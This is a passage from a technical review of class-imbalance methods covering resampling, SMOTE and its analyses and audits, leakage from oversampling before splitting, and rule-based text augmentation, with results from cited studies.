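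They tested the new loss on cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1, and on celebrity faces, using networks that fitted every training image. Weighting the examples made little difference with cross-entropy but improved results with the new loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. In their theory, the weight should be the cube of the imbalance ratio, or 1,000 for the cats and dogs. They used a power of 1.5 instead, which gives about 32, because larger weights made training unstable. The new loss had a smaller advantage over other well-tuned corrections, and on the cats and dogs it did about as well as the logit-adjusted loss.

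### Discarding common examples instead

Subsetting discards frequent examples until the classes are equal in size. Unlike copying, it can change which points constrain the boundary. If it happens to remove the common examples between −1 and 0, the maximum-margin boundary in the one-dimensional case moves from 2 to 1.5. Discarding images of one class also clearly changed the final predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. However, subsetting loses the information in the discarded examples.

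In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on four datasets with rare subgroups: celebrity faces (CelebA), birds on land and water backgrounds (Waterbirds), sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and online comments that may be toxic (CivilComments). The table gives worst-group accuracy when they balanced only the classes and did not use subgroup labels in training.

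| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Upsampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Subsetting | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |

Upsampling does best on every dataset, but some of the differences are probably noise. MultiNLI's classes are almost equal in size, so subsetting removes only about 300 of its 206,000 examples, yet the result is 2.7 points lower than without balancing. Gaps of two or three points elsewhere in the table are therefore weak evidence. The 16-point gap on CivilComments, where subsetting discards 77% of the data, is much too large to be noise.

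LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found almost the opposite on CelebA and CivilComments. Under both upsampling and reweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on and ended no better than without balancing. On CelebA, subsetting gave the best result, 74.1%.

The results probably disagree mainly because training stopped at different points. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the model from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which required subgroup labels for that data. LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings and trained until the loss on the training data was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. They note that well-chosen early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. Despite their results for class balancing,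 Idrissi and colleagues advise developers to try subsetting first, partly because its performance stays stable in long training runs.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare subgroup within the rare class, such as the 1,387 blond men among CelebA's 162,770 training images. Upsampling shows each of these pictures nearly six times as often as a picture of someone who isn't blond. The collapse may also occur because, according to the maximum-margin argument, a network trained for long enough returns to roughly where it would have been without weights.

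Which subgroup is rare also determines whether subsetting helps. Waterbirds has two small groups, one in each class:

| Group | Original images | After subsetting | After the 2:1 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 1,057 | about 2,115 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 | about 111 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 1,057 |

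In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, so subsetting discards more than two thirds of them, including most of the scarce pictures of landbirds on water. This lowered worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the non-blond class has similar numbers of men and women, so the discarded pictures come from two large groups. All the blond men remain, and their share of the data triples to 2.9%.

The last column of the table shows the mixture method, a compromise that LaBonte and colleagues propose. It discards examples from the larger class only until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then upsamples the smaller class to make up the remaining difference. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2:1 gave the best worst-group accuracy, 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3:1 reached 77.6% and also beat the other methods, but on CelebA the mixture did worse than plain subsetting.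 Choosing the ratio doesn't require subgroup labels, because selecting the model by its accuracy on the worse class led to the same choice as using those labels on all three datasets.

### Balancing late in training

A model too small to fit every training example must make some errors, and example weights influence which ones. The last layer of a large network is often too small in this sense when trained alone. In 2020, Kang and colleagues trained whole networks without resampling, then retrained only the last layer on class-balanced batches. This two-stage method gave the best accuracy in their image recognition experiments, according to *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (Obuchi and Tanaka, 2024).

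Obuchi and Tanaka study why leaving balancing out of the first stage might help. In their model, two classes form equally wide clouds of points around opposite centres, and the feature to learn is the direction from one centre to the other. If the boundary lies halfway between the centres, unweighted training recovers this direction best, however imbalanced the classes are. Their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that isn't fully rigorous, but simulations closely matched its results.

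Unweighted training has an advantage because it uses all the data evenly. A rare example and a common one are equally informative about the direction, and weighting makes the estimate depend on fewer of them. With 1,000 common examples of weight 1 and ten rare ones of weight 100, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 40 examples. The result assumes the clouds are equally wide, but a real rare class may vary more than a common one.

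For the second stage, reweighting may be better than subsetting. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses last-layer retraining and finds that subsetting gives much higher error in both classes than reweighting, because it leaves too few examples for the number of features. Suppose a last layer has 500 features and 10,000 training examples, 1% of them rare. Subsetting leaves 200 examples, 100 from each class, and the layer can probably fit them all exactly. The two methods perform equally well only when examples greatly outnumber features.

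Another way to delay balancing is to change the sampling gradually. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, compared four sampling methods on a version of CIFAR-100 with 5 to 500 training images per category. Uniform sampling draws every image equally often, while class-balanced sampling draws every category equally often. Square-root sampling draws categories in proportion to the square root of their size. Progressive sampling starts out uniform and becomes class-balanced by the end of training. The results are averages over three runs, using a test set with equal numbers of images from every category.

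| Training images per category | Uniform | Square-root | Class-balanced | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 10.8% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 13.5% |
| 21 to 100 | 38.4% | 36.5% | 32.1% | 38.6% |
| More than 100 | 66.7% | 63.8% | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| All categories | 39.7% | 38.1% | 34.0% | 40.0% |

Class-balanced sampling lowered the network's accuracy on every group of categories, including the rarest. At an imbalance ratio of 50, where the smallest categories have nine images, it still lowered overall accuracy, but accuracy on the rarest categories was about the same as with uniform sampling (14.1% versus 13.9%). At a ratio of 10, the choice of method changed overall accuracy by less than two percentage points.

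Yuan suggests that noisy gradients contribute to the failure and estimates that balancing multiplies the gradient variance from a five-image category by about 470. The formulas of An and colleagues give that figure for reweighting, but drawing the images more often would multiply the variance by only about 22. Overfitting, which Yuan also blames, seems more important. Over 200 epochs, uniform sampling shows each image 200 times, while class-balanced sampling shows each image from a five-image category about 4,300 times. Class-balanced sampling also shows each image from the largest categories only about 43 times, so the network learns less from the most varied part of the data.

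Progressive sampling raised accuracy on the rarest categories in all three runs, by 2.7 points on average, but its small lead in overall accuracy was within the noise. The gradual change in sampling may not have caused the gain on rare categories. That gain appeared mostly after epoch 160, when the sampling was already 80% of the way to balanced, but Yuan also cut the learning rate to a hundredth at that point.

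Li, Xu and colleagues recommend the reverse order for translation. Their schedule upsamples scarce languages heavily in the first half of training and then returns to natural proportions. Compared with natural proportions throughout, it improved translation into scarce languages by 3.1 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and lowered scores for common languages by 0.2. A difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting advice. A translation model receives the target language as an input, so it has no prior over languages to correct, and upsampling mainly speeds up learning. Stopping the upsampling early limits overfitting. An image classifier has to choose among the categories, and ending training with balanced sampling brings its prior closer to that of a balanced test set.

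Even so, progressive sampling provides only part of the gain that correcting the prior directly can achieve. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, logit adjustment alone reached about twice Yuan's accuracy on the rarest categories of CIFAR-100 at the same imbalance ratio. That network was also more accurate overall, so better training may explain some of the difference.

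## What do SMOTE and other interpolation rules add to a rare class?

Copying gives a rare class more weight in training but no new inputs. Interpolation rules create new inputs by placing points between existing rare examples. The best known is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced in 2002. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counts 34,416 works that cite SMOTE, half of them outside computer science.

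Developers mostly use SMOTE on tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers, such as a card transaction or a patient record. (Text has to be turned into numbers first, for example as sentence embeddings.) On such data, SMOTE mostly has the same effect as a class weight, and the rest of its effect doesn't reliably help.

### How SMOTE makes a point

SMOTE makes one synthetic example in five steps:

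1. Pick a rare example at random.
2. Find its K nearest neighbours among the other rare examples. K is usually 5.
3. Pick one of these neighbours at random.
4. Draw a random weight λ between 0 and 1.
5. Place a new point at example + λ × (neighbour − example) and label it rare.

The developer repeats this until the classes reach the desired ratio, which is usually 1 to 1.

Suppose each card transaction has two features, the amount in hundreds of dollars and the number of purchases in the past hour. Two known frauds are at (1, 2) and (3, 6). With a weight of 0.25, SMOTE adds a synthetic fraud a quarter of the way from the first to the second, at (1, 2) + 0.25 × (2, 4) = (1.5, 3), which is a $150 transaction after three purchases. A weight of 0.3 would give 3.2 purchases, which is impossible.

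Interpolation assumes that any point between two rare examples also belongs to the rare class. This can be false when the class is small. Suppose ten known frauds form two distant groups of five, and SMOTE interpolates between each fraud and one of its five nearest neighbours, chosen at random. Each fraud has only four neighbours in its own group, so the fifth is in the other group. About one in five synthetic points then falls on a line across the gap, where all the real transactions may be honest.

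SMOTE's new points may not change the boundary that a linear classifier finally learns. The score at a new point is (1 − λ) times one parent's score plus λ times the other's, so if both parents are on the correct side of the boundary, the new point is at least as far from it as the nearer parent. SMOTE therefore leaves the maximum-margin boundary where it was, as copying does. Models with nonlinear boundaries, such as trees and neural networks, can respond to the new points.

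### Near-copies in the middle, gaps at the edge

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, prove three properties of SMOTE. The first, which follows directly from SMOTE's interpolation rule, is that every synthetic point lies inside the convex hull of the class's training examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If an unusual kind of fraud lies outside that hull, SMOTE can't produce examples of it.

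The second property is that synthetic points approach copies of the originals as the class grows. With K fixed at 5, the nearest neighbours move closer and closer, and so do the points between them. The distribution of synthetic points therefore approaches the true one, but each point carries little that its parent didn't. The typical distance between a synthetic point and the example it started from is of the order

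(K/n)^(1/d)

where n is the number of rare examples and d the number of features. With two features, going from 100 rare examples to 10,000 shrinks this distance by a factor of ten. With 50 features, it shrinks by only 9%, so the tendency to copy matters mainly for large classes with few features.

When a rare class has only six examples and K = 5, SMOTE treats every other example as a neighbour, so it interpolates between random pairs. The synthetic points then have the right average but only two thirds of the class's variance, because (1 − λ)² + λ² averages 2/3. This makes the class look even more uniform, when it already looks too uniform because it has so few examples.

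The third property is that synthetic points are sparse near the edge of the class. In a ball-shaped class, a synthetic point can lie within a distance ε of the edge only if at least one of its parents does, and few examples are that close. Sakho and colleagues prove that the density of synthetic points near the edge falls at least as fast as ε^(1/4), even if the real class is equally dense everywhere. Raising K makes the synthetic points more varied but widens the sparse region. Edge examples are often the hardest to classify, which is why variants such as Borderline-SMOTE concentrate on the region where the classes meet.

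### Tests on 13 datasets

Sakho and colleagues compared ten existing strategies for imbalanced data and two new ones on 13 tabular datasets, mainly with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Doing nothing about the imbalance gave the highest area under the precision-recall curve on 11 of the 13 datasets.

They then discarded rare examples until the rare class made up 20%, 10% or 1% of the data. One of their new strategies, Multivariate Gaussian SMOTE (MGS), did well in this setting. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to a rare example and its d + 1 nearest neighbours, then draws new points from it, which can fall outside the convex hull. The table covers the six datasets on which at least one strategy beat doing nothing by more than a standard deviation.

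| Dataset, share of rare class | Nothing | Copying | SMOTE | MGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud, 0.2% | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| Abalone, 1% | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Phoneme, 1% | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| Haberman, 10% | 0.252 | 0.295 | 0.306 | 0.311 |
| Magic telescope, 20% | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| California housing, 1% | 0.298 | 0.277 | 0.242 | 0.322 |
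| Average | 0.388 | 0.395 | 0.391 | 0.409 |

Ordinary SMOTE beat copying on only two of the six datasets. MGS had the best or joint best score of all twelve strategies on four of them. Its gain on Phoneme is too large to dismiss, and it can't come from a moved threshold, since the metric doesn't use one. But the averages make rebalancing look better than it is, because the table leaves out the datasets on which no strategy clearly helped. Sakho and colleagues also drew only one reduced sample per dataset and ratio. For Phoneme, that sample had about 39 rare examples, and another draw might have changed which strategy scored best.

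### A class weight plus a distortion

Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, derive what synthetic points do to a classifier's logits. Let π₁ be the share of the rare class and f₁(x) its class-conditional density at x, and let π₀ and f₀(x) be the same for the common class. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is rare are

π₁f₁(x) / π₀f₀(x)

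Now add synthetic rare examples with total mass w and density g(x). The common class stays the same, so the odds in the new training data are

[π₁f₁(x) + w g(x)] / π₀f₀(x)

Dividing the second expression by the first and taking the logarithm gives the shift in the logit:

log(1 + (w/π₁) × (g(x)/f₁(x)))

If the synthetic points follow the true distribution, g(x)/f₁(x) is 1 and the shift is log((π₁ + w)/π₁) for every input. A class weight of (π₁ + w)/π₁ would have the same effect, and a developer can undo it by subtracting a constant. If g differs from f₁, the shift varies from input to input. Hassanat and colleagues call this variable part a geometric distortion.

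Suppose 1% of transactions are fraudulent and a developer adds synthetic frauds until the classes are equal in size, so w = 0.98. The constant part is log 99, or about 4.6.

| Synthetic density relative to true density | Shift in logit | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | +0.7 |

Halving or doubling the density has little effect compared with a shift of 4.6, but leaving a region empty has a large one. SMOTE puts few points near the edge of the class and none outside the convex hull of its training examples, so an unusual fraud in either place gets little or none of the boost that a class weight would have given it.

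Hassanat and colleagues tested the identity with logistic regression on five datasets, giving each model the single constant correction that suited it best. This correction restored class-weighted models to the calibration of a model trained on the original data, but 86% of the models trained on synthetic points remained worse calibrated.

The identity applies to a model that has learned the posterior of its training data exactly, and any distortion of the data harms such a model. A real model trained on a few dozen rare examples has not learned f₁, and class weighting adds no information about it because it only increases the weight of those examples. Copies and SMOTE points both roughly approximate the true distribution, and the algebra doesn't show which is better for a given dataset.

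### The audit of 91 methods

Hassanat and colleagues also tested 91 oversampling methods, most of them derived from SMOTE, on datasets from medicine, finance, road safety and forestry. They resampled only the training data. Across 614 combinations of method and dataset, oversampling raised F1 by a median of 0.06 compared with no resampling. The median change in the area under the ROC curve was −0.0002, and in the area under the precision-recall curve −0.0026. Oversampling had shifted the models' operating point without improving how they ranked cases, and a developer can get the same shift by lowering the classification threshold.

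Calibration usually got worse, though how often depended on the classifier. If we add up the reported counts, calibration error rose in 93% of cases with logistic regression, 70% with XGBoost and 58% with LightGBM. The last two build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. On the road accident data, most methods didn't worsen the calibration of either tree-based model.

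In a stricter test, Hassanat and colleagues compared each method with the best of three simple baselines: no resampling, a class weight and a tuned threshold. The best oversampling method was not significantly better than the best baseline for any of the 17 pairs of dataset and classifier. This is weak evidence on some datasets. The thoracic surgery data contain only 70 deaths, about 21 of them in the test set, and the confidence interval for the best method's change in F1 with logistic regression runs from −0.045 to 0.194. The accident data are more informative because they contain 12,669 cases, 1,856 of them in the rare class. On these data, none of 87 methods beat a tuned threshold with either tree-based model.

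The group had already argued against oversampling in *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning* (2022), so similar findings from other researchers are useful. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 42 tasks. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of comparisons by G-mean, the square root of the product of recall on the rare class and recall on the common class. It did better in 49.7% by area under the ROC curve and 34.3% by area under the precision-recall curve. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without any synthetic data beat SMOTE even on G-mean, by about 0.04. SMOTE also lowered both areas for TabPFN, a model that is pretrained on synthetic tables and labels a new table without further training.

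The main evidence for SMOTE is a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues describe. It covered 85 oversampling methods and 104 datasets. SMOTE improved the average area under the ROC curve for all four classifiers, from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree and from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine. These gains are in how well the classifiers rank cases. The benchmark didn't include a strong tree ensemble or class weights, so it supports SMOTE mainly for weaker classifiers. A single tree gives only coarse scores, and Sakho and colleagues suggest that synthetic points help trees because distinct points allow more splits than copies do.

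Papers that propose a new variant report far more favourable results. According to Intharah and colleagues, the new method beats SMOTE in 79% of the published comparisons that have a winner, and 68 of 69 such papers rank their own method first. In about half of the 71 experimental studies they examined, the researchers chose settings using results on the evaluation data. The only study with a preregistered protocol found its new method no better than class weights, copying or doing nothing.

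### A validity test that real examples fail

Hassanat and colleagues also argue that synthetic points are often invalid. The usual check finds the real example nearest to each synthetic point and counts the point as valid if that example belongs to the rare class. But the nearest example is often one of the rare examples used to generate the point, so points pass too easily. Hassanat and colleagues instead generate points from half of the data and look for the nearest example in the other half. On the accident data, the median method had an invalidity of 4% under the usual check and 84.5% under the new one.

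The improved check fixes a real flaw, but real rare examples fail it about as often as synthetic ones. 84.5% of the synthetic points failed, but so did 83.6% of the real rare examples, so the high failure rate doesn't mean that the synthetic points are bad imitations. On a diabetes dataset, 51% of real examples and 49% of synthetic ones failed, and on card fraud both figures were about 18%.

This is because the test estimates the average probability that a point belongs to the common class, with that class at its natural frequency. In the voice assistant example, only 17% of the training utterances worded "Is the pressure low?" were about tires, so the test would count a real tire request with that wording as 83% invalid. Where classes overlap, most inputs that look like the rare class belong to the common one, and even a perfect generator of rare-class examples would have to produce such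 inputs.

Hassanat and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as a floor set by the data, but it makes their pass mark of less than 10% invalidity hard to defend. On the fraud data, 15 of 69 methods passed while real frauds, at 17.6%, did not, so those methods must have avoided regions where real frauds occur. A more useful test would compare synthetic points with held-out real ones and reward a small difference. By that standard the typical method does fairly well on average invalidity, though two sets of points with the same average can still differ in many other ways.

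The case against SMOTE therefore rests on the performance results, but the audit covers only two-class problems with tabular features. An assistant with 150 intents has many rare categories that compete with one another. Intharah and colleagues found that only 13 of 37 SMOTE-type methods had ever been run with three or more classes, and they cite a 2026 benchmark by Liu and Luo in which resampling was more competitive on multiclass tasks than on two-class ones.

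### Risk bounds and reported gains

Some recent theory is more favourable to SMOTE, at least at first sight. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, bound the gap between a model's average loss on SMOTE points and its expected loss on the true rare class. The bound is of the order

n₁^(−1/2) + (K/n₁)^(1/d)

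where n₁ is the number of rare examples. Both terms go to zero as n₁ grows, so training on SMOTE points eventually gives close to the lowest balanced error the model can reach.

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from moving points away from real examples. With 1,000 rare examples and ten features, the first is 0.03 and the second is at least 0.59, ignoring constants. Copies stay where the real examples are, so a similar bound for copying could omit the second term. In this example, the full theorem gives the same bound at 95% confidence for any K up to about 90, so it offers little reason to choose K = 5 specifically, although Ahmad and colleagues see it as support for that value.

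*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) compares SMOTE directly with copying. It splits the excess error into the part that would remain even with truly balanced data and a "cost of transfer", which depends on how far the estimated rare class is from the real one. In moderately high dimensions, the cost of transfer is higher for SMOTE than for random copying, and the paper's experiments support this. The result favours copying on the question that the logit identity leaves open.

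Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, prove that under certain conditions SMOTE introduces a non-negligible error into the loss. They propose estimating this error on the common class, where real data are plentiful. The developer takes about as many common examples as there are rare ones, runs SMOTE on them, and compares the loss on the synthetic points with the loss on the remaining real ones. Adding the difference to the training loss corrects for the error, provided the error is similar in both classes. The correction helps most when the error is large.

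Reports of practical gains need a similar breakdown. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested SMOTE on 45 two-class tasks and found that SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.076 on average, compared with 0.059 for a tuned threshold alone. The average hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Gain from tuned threshold | Gain from SMOTE and tuned threshold |
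|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

SMOTE's whole advantage comes from the neural network. For the other three models, adding SMOTE to a tuned threshold lowered F1. The network's gain is large, but interpolation may not be the cause. Showing a network more rare examples can help it learn the class sooner, and copies would do that as well. Musayev didn't test copies with the network, or class weights, which the software didn't accept for it. Thirty of the 45 tasks used artificial data.

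*Conditional Data Synthesis Augmentation* (2025) reports gains from training a diffusion model on part of the training set and adding the generated examples to the rest. In a simulation with 1,400 examples of one class and 3,800 of the other, this augmentation improved predictions, and transfer learning improved them further. That fits an exception Hassanat and colleagues allow for generators that bring in knowledge from outside the training sample. Interpolation adds no outside knowledge. The imbalance in the simulation was also mild, at a ratio of 2.7.

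In many applications, the main constraint is how many alarms staff can follow up. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) shows that the best rule is then to flag the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios until that budget runs out. SMOTE makes a model flag more cases without tying the number to the budget. If a model finds 80% of frauds by flagging 5% of transactions, but staff can check only 2% of transactions, chosen at random from those flagged, they will catch 32% of frauds. On data about credit card defaults in Taiwan, classifiers built around the budget clearly beat SMOTE when the imbalance was high. Part of that lead probably comes from the measure, which penalizes classifiers for exceeding the budget, because SMOTE was applied without that limit.

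### Oversampling before the split

Many published gains from SMOTE are also too large because the researchers oversampled the data before splitting it into training and test sets. This leaks information about the test examples into training, as copying examples before the split does.

If a researcher makes nine synthetic points from each rare example and then puts a random 20% of all rows in the test set, a synthetic test point has about a 96% chance that at least one of the two real examples it was made from is in the training set. Both are in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A real test example from the rare class almost certainly has synthetic points made from it in the training set, labeled as the rare class. A model that memorizes its training data can therefore label both kinds of test point correctly.

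Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the inflation by running the same models with and without the mistake. On 777 imbalanced datasets, SMOTE inflated the ROC area about as much as copying did, by an average of 0.55 standard deviations compared with 0.56, where the standard deviation is that of the inflation across datasets. Interpolated points evidently don't differ enough from their parents to prevent the leak.

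In Roth's experiments, oversampling inflated the ROC area most on small datasets, by 0.25 on samples of 50 rows, 0.11 on 500 and 0.07 on 2,000. These figures are much larger than the differences between methods in properly run comparisons. Roth describes the copies as staying on one side of the split in one passage, but describes oversampling before splitting in the results section. The second description seems more likely, because inflation this large would otherwise be hard to explain.

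The mistake is common. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem and obtained the full text of 110. In 46 of them, the researchers had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. In 41, they had resampled only the training data, and in the other 23 they didn't say which they had done. After weighting by the number of papers published in each period, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers have the leak, with no clear trend over time. They also describe a reanalysis by Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) of more than 20 studies that predicted preterm birth with near-perfect scores. The scores collapsed when Vandewiele and colleagues split the data before oversampling.

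## What do hand-written rules for text cover, and what do they miss?

Most hand-written rules for text use something the developer knows about language, such as that "inflate" can replace "pump" or that one city name can replace another, whereas SMOTE uses only the distances between examples. If that knowledge is correct, a rule can add variety that duplication doesn't. But a rule varies only the parts of a sentence that its writer chose, and some edits change a sentence's meaning without changing its label, so the label may no longer be correct.

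### Templates and slots

A template is a sentence with gaps, called slots, and a list of phrases for each slot. For tire_pressure, a developer might write "[verb] the pressure in my [part]", with four verbs ("check", "measure", "read" and "test") and five parts (the four tires and the spare). This template gives 20 sentences, from "Check the pressure in my front left tire" to "Test the pressure in my spare tire", but it can't produce a request with a different structure, such as "Are my tires under-inflated".

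The template covers every tire on the car, but it leaves out questions, indirect requests such as "The car keeps pulling to the left", and words such as "air" and "flat". If drivers ask in 50 equally common ways, as in the earlier example, all 20 sentences probably use just one of those ways and cover 2% of requests. Even if the developer turned each of the ten original utterances into a template that produces 20 sentences, the resulting 200 sentences would cover the same 18% of requests as the originals.

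Templates can also teach the model a false pattern. If the developer adds the 20 sentences to the ten originals, at least two thirds of the examples contain the words "the pressure in my", and the model may learn to rely on them. Every verb must also fit every part without changing the label. If someone adds "brakes" to the list of parts, the template adds "Check the pressure in my brakes" to the training data, labeled as a request about tires.

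Slots are most useful in slot filling, where the model has to find the slot values themselves. Many assistants do this to extract details such as a destination or a price range. In *Simple is Better!*, Louvan and Magnini tested a rule that replaces a labelled phrase with another from the training data that has the same label, such as "cheapest" with "least expensive". They also tried generating the new phrase with a language model, and rotating parts of the sentence around its main verb. The table gives results for BERT trained on a tenth of the usual data. ATIS contains questions about flights, and SNIPS contains requests to a voice assistant.

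| Added examples | Slot F1, ATIS | Slot F1, SNIPS | Intent accuracy, ATIS | Intent accuracy, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 89.2 | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Phrases with the same label | 90.4 | 90.7 | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Phrases from a language model | 87.9 | 85.7 | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| Rotated sentences | 89.6 | 89.4 | 94.5% | 96.8% |

Same-label phrases helped on two datasets but made no clear difference on a third, where BERT already did well. The language model often produced phrases that fitted the sentence but not the slot label, such as "earliest" for "cheapest". These replacements lowered slot F1 below the result without augmentation. They barely affected intent accuracy, because an edit that changes the label for one task can preserve it for another, and a request for the earliest flight is still a request for a flight.

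The gains from same-label phrases persisted in larger pretrained models. On SNIPS, slot F1 rose from 89.2 to 92.5 for the large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. But the experiments made all the data scarce, so they don't show how much the rule would help one rare intent among many common ones.

### Word edits that change the label

*EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) proposed four edits that need no knowledge of the task: replacing words with dictionary synonyms, inserting a synonym at a random position, swapping two words, and deleting words at random. On five classification tasks, using networks without pretraining, these edits raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples and from 87.8% to 88.6% with all the data.

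The edits worked best when they changed about a tenth of the words, and heavy deletion did serious harm. This is a problem for voice commands because they are short. "Check my car's tire pressure" has five words, so even one edit changes a fifth of it.

A single edit can also change the correct label. Deleting one word from "Is the tire pressure low?" leaves "Is the pressure low?", which in the earlier example was about tires only 17% of the time. Deleting two words from "Check my car's tire pressure" can leave "Check my pressure", which sounds like a medical request. A synonym dictionary may list "weary" for "tire". Swapping the cities in "flights from Chicago to Milwaukee" keeps the intent but reverses the origin and destination.

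Wei and Zou checked for such changes on one task by plotting a trained network's internal features for original and edited sentences. The edited sentences lay close to their originals, and they took this as a sign that most labels were still right. This is weak evidence, because the plot shows how the network represents the sentences rather than what they mean. A network that ignored the word "not" would place "good" and "not good" close together even though their meanings are opposite.

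In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) argue that deleting words can remove information and mislead the network. They insert only punctuation marks instead, and this outperformed the four edits on all five datasets they tried. Random punctuation adds no vocabulary or sentence structure, so the result suggests that much of the benefit of word edits comes from making the network less sensitive to small disturbances rather than from better coverage.

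Pretraining removes most of the benefit of augmentation. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested the four word edits and back-translation on six datasets, tuning each model separately with and without augmentation. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. For the three pretrained models, it shows the better of the two methods. The first two rows come from Wei and Zou's experiments on a partly different set of tasks.

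| Model | 500 training examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| CNN, not pretrained | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| XLNet | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | −0.1 | 0.0 |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of augmentation, because it was given two attempts at beating the baseline and twice as many tuning runs. Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides the variety that the edits are meant to add, since RoBERTa and XLNet, which had more pretraining than BERT, gained least. They also found that film reviews which an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation, but RoBERTa classified correctly without it, contained many unusual words. Those words had probably appeared in RoBERTa's pretraining data. Like Louvan and Magnini, they tested augmentation on small datasets rather than on rare classes.

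### Back-translation

Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back. "Should I pump my tires" might return as "Should I inflate my tires". Unlike templates and SMOTE, it can supply words that appear in none of the developer's ten utterances, because the translation models have learned from far more text. But a good translation preserves meaning, so a question about adding air won't become a remark about a warning light.

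In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) compared back-translation with copying and other methods on rare labels. They augmented the five rarest emotion labels in a set of Reddit comments, from grief (75 comments) to embarrassment (291). They back-translated through ten languages with each of five translation systems. They also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 paraphrase the comments or write new ones, which is closer to a learned generator than to a rule. The table gives macro F1 on the five rare labels for two pretrained classifiers.

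| Added examples | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Copies, threefold | 0.330 | 0.229 |
| Copies, fivefold | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| Paraphrases (6 set-ups) | 0.256 to 0.388 | 0.213 to 0.307 |
| New comments (4 set-ups) | 0.243 to 0.326 | 0.255 to 0.309 |
| Back-translations (5 set-ups) | 0.293 to 0.377 | 0.298 to 0.387 |

Copying accounts for most of the improvement. Of the 15 set-ups that produced new text, only two beat fivefold copying by more than 0.02 with LaBSE, and only two with DistilBERT. The most convincing was back-translation with DeepL, a commercial translation service, which beat copying by 0.05 with one classifier and 0.08 with the other. This lead may be partly due to quantity, since translating through ten languages can give up to ten new versions of each comment. More copies might have narrowed the gap for DistilBERT, which improved a lot when copying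 increased from threefold to fivefold, but LaBSE didn't improve with that increase.

Back-translations from GPT-4-turbo had an average similarity of only 0.15 to the original comments, compared with 0.87 for DeepL, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The GPT-4-turbo versions had apparently lost most of the meaning, yet they raised macro F1 to 0.309 and 0.313, about as much as fivefold copying did. A rise in F1 on a rare label may therefore come only from the label's greater weight in training, so it isn't good evidence that the new examples are faithful or varied.

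### Recombining fragments

Recombination builds new examples from pieces of existing ones. *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Jia and Liang, 2016) applies it to semantic parsing, which turns a question into a formal database query. Given "what states border texas?" and its query, the method can replace "texas" with "ohio" in both. This changes the input and the correct output together, whereas a word edit keeps the original label, which may no longer be correct.

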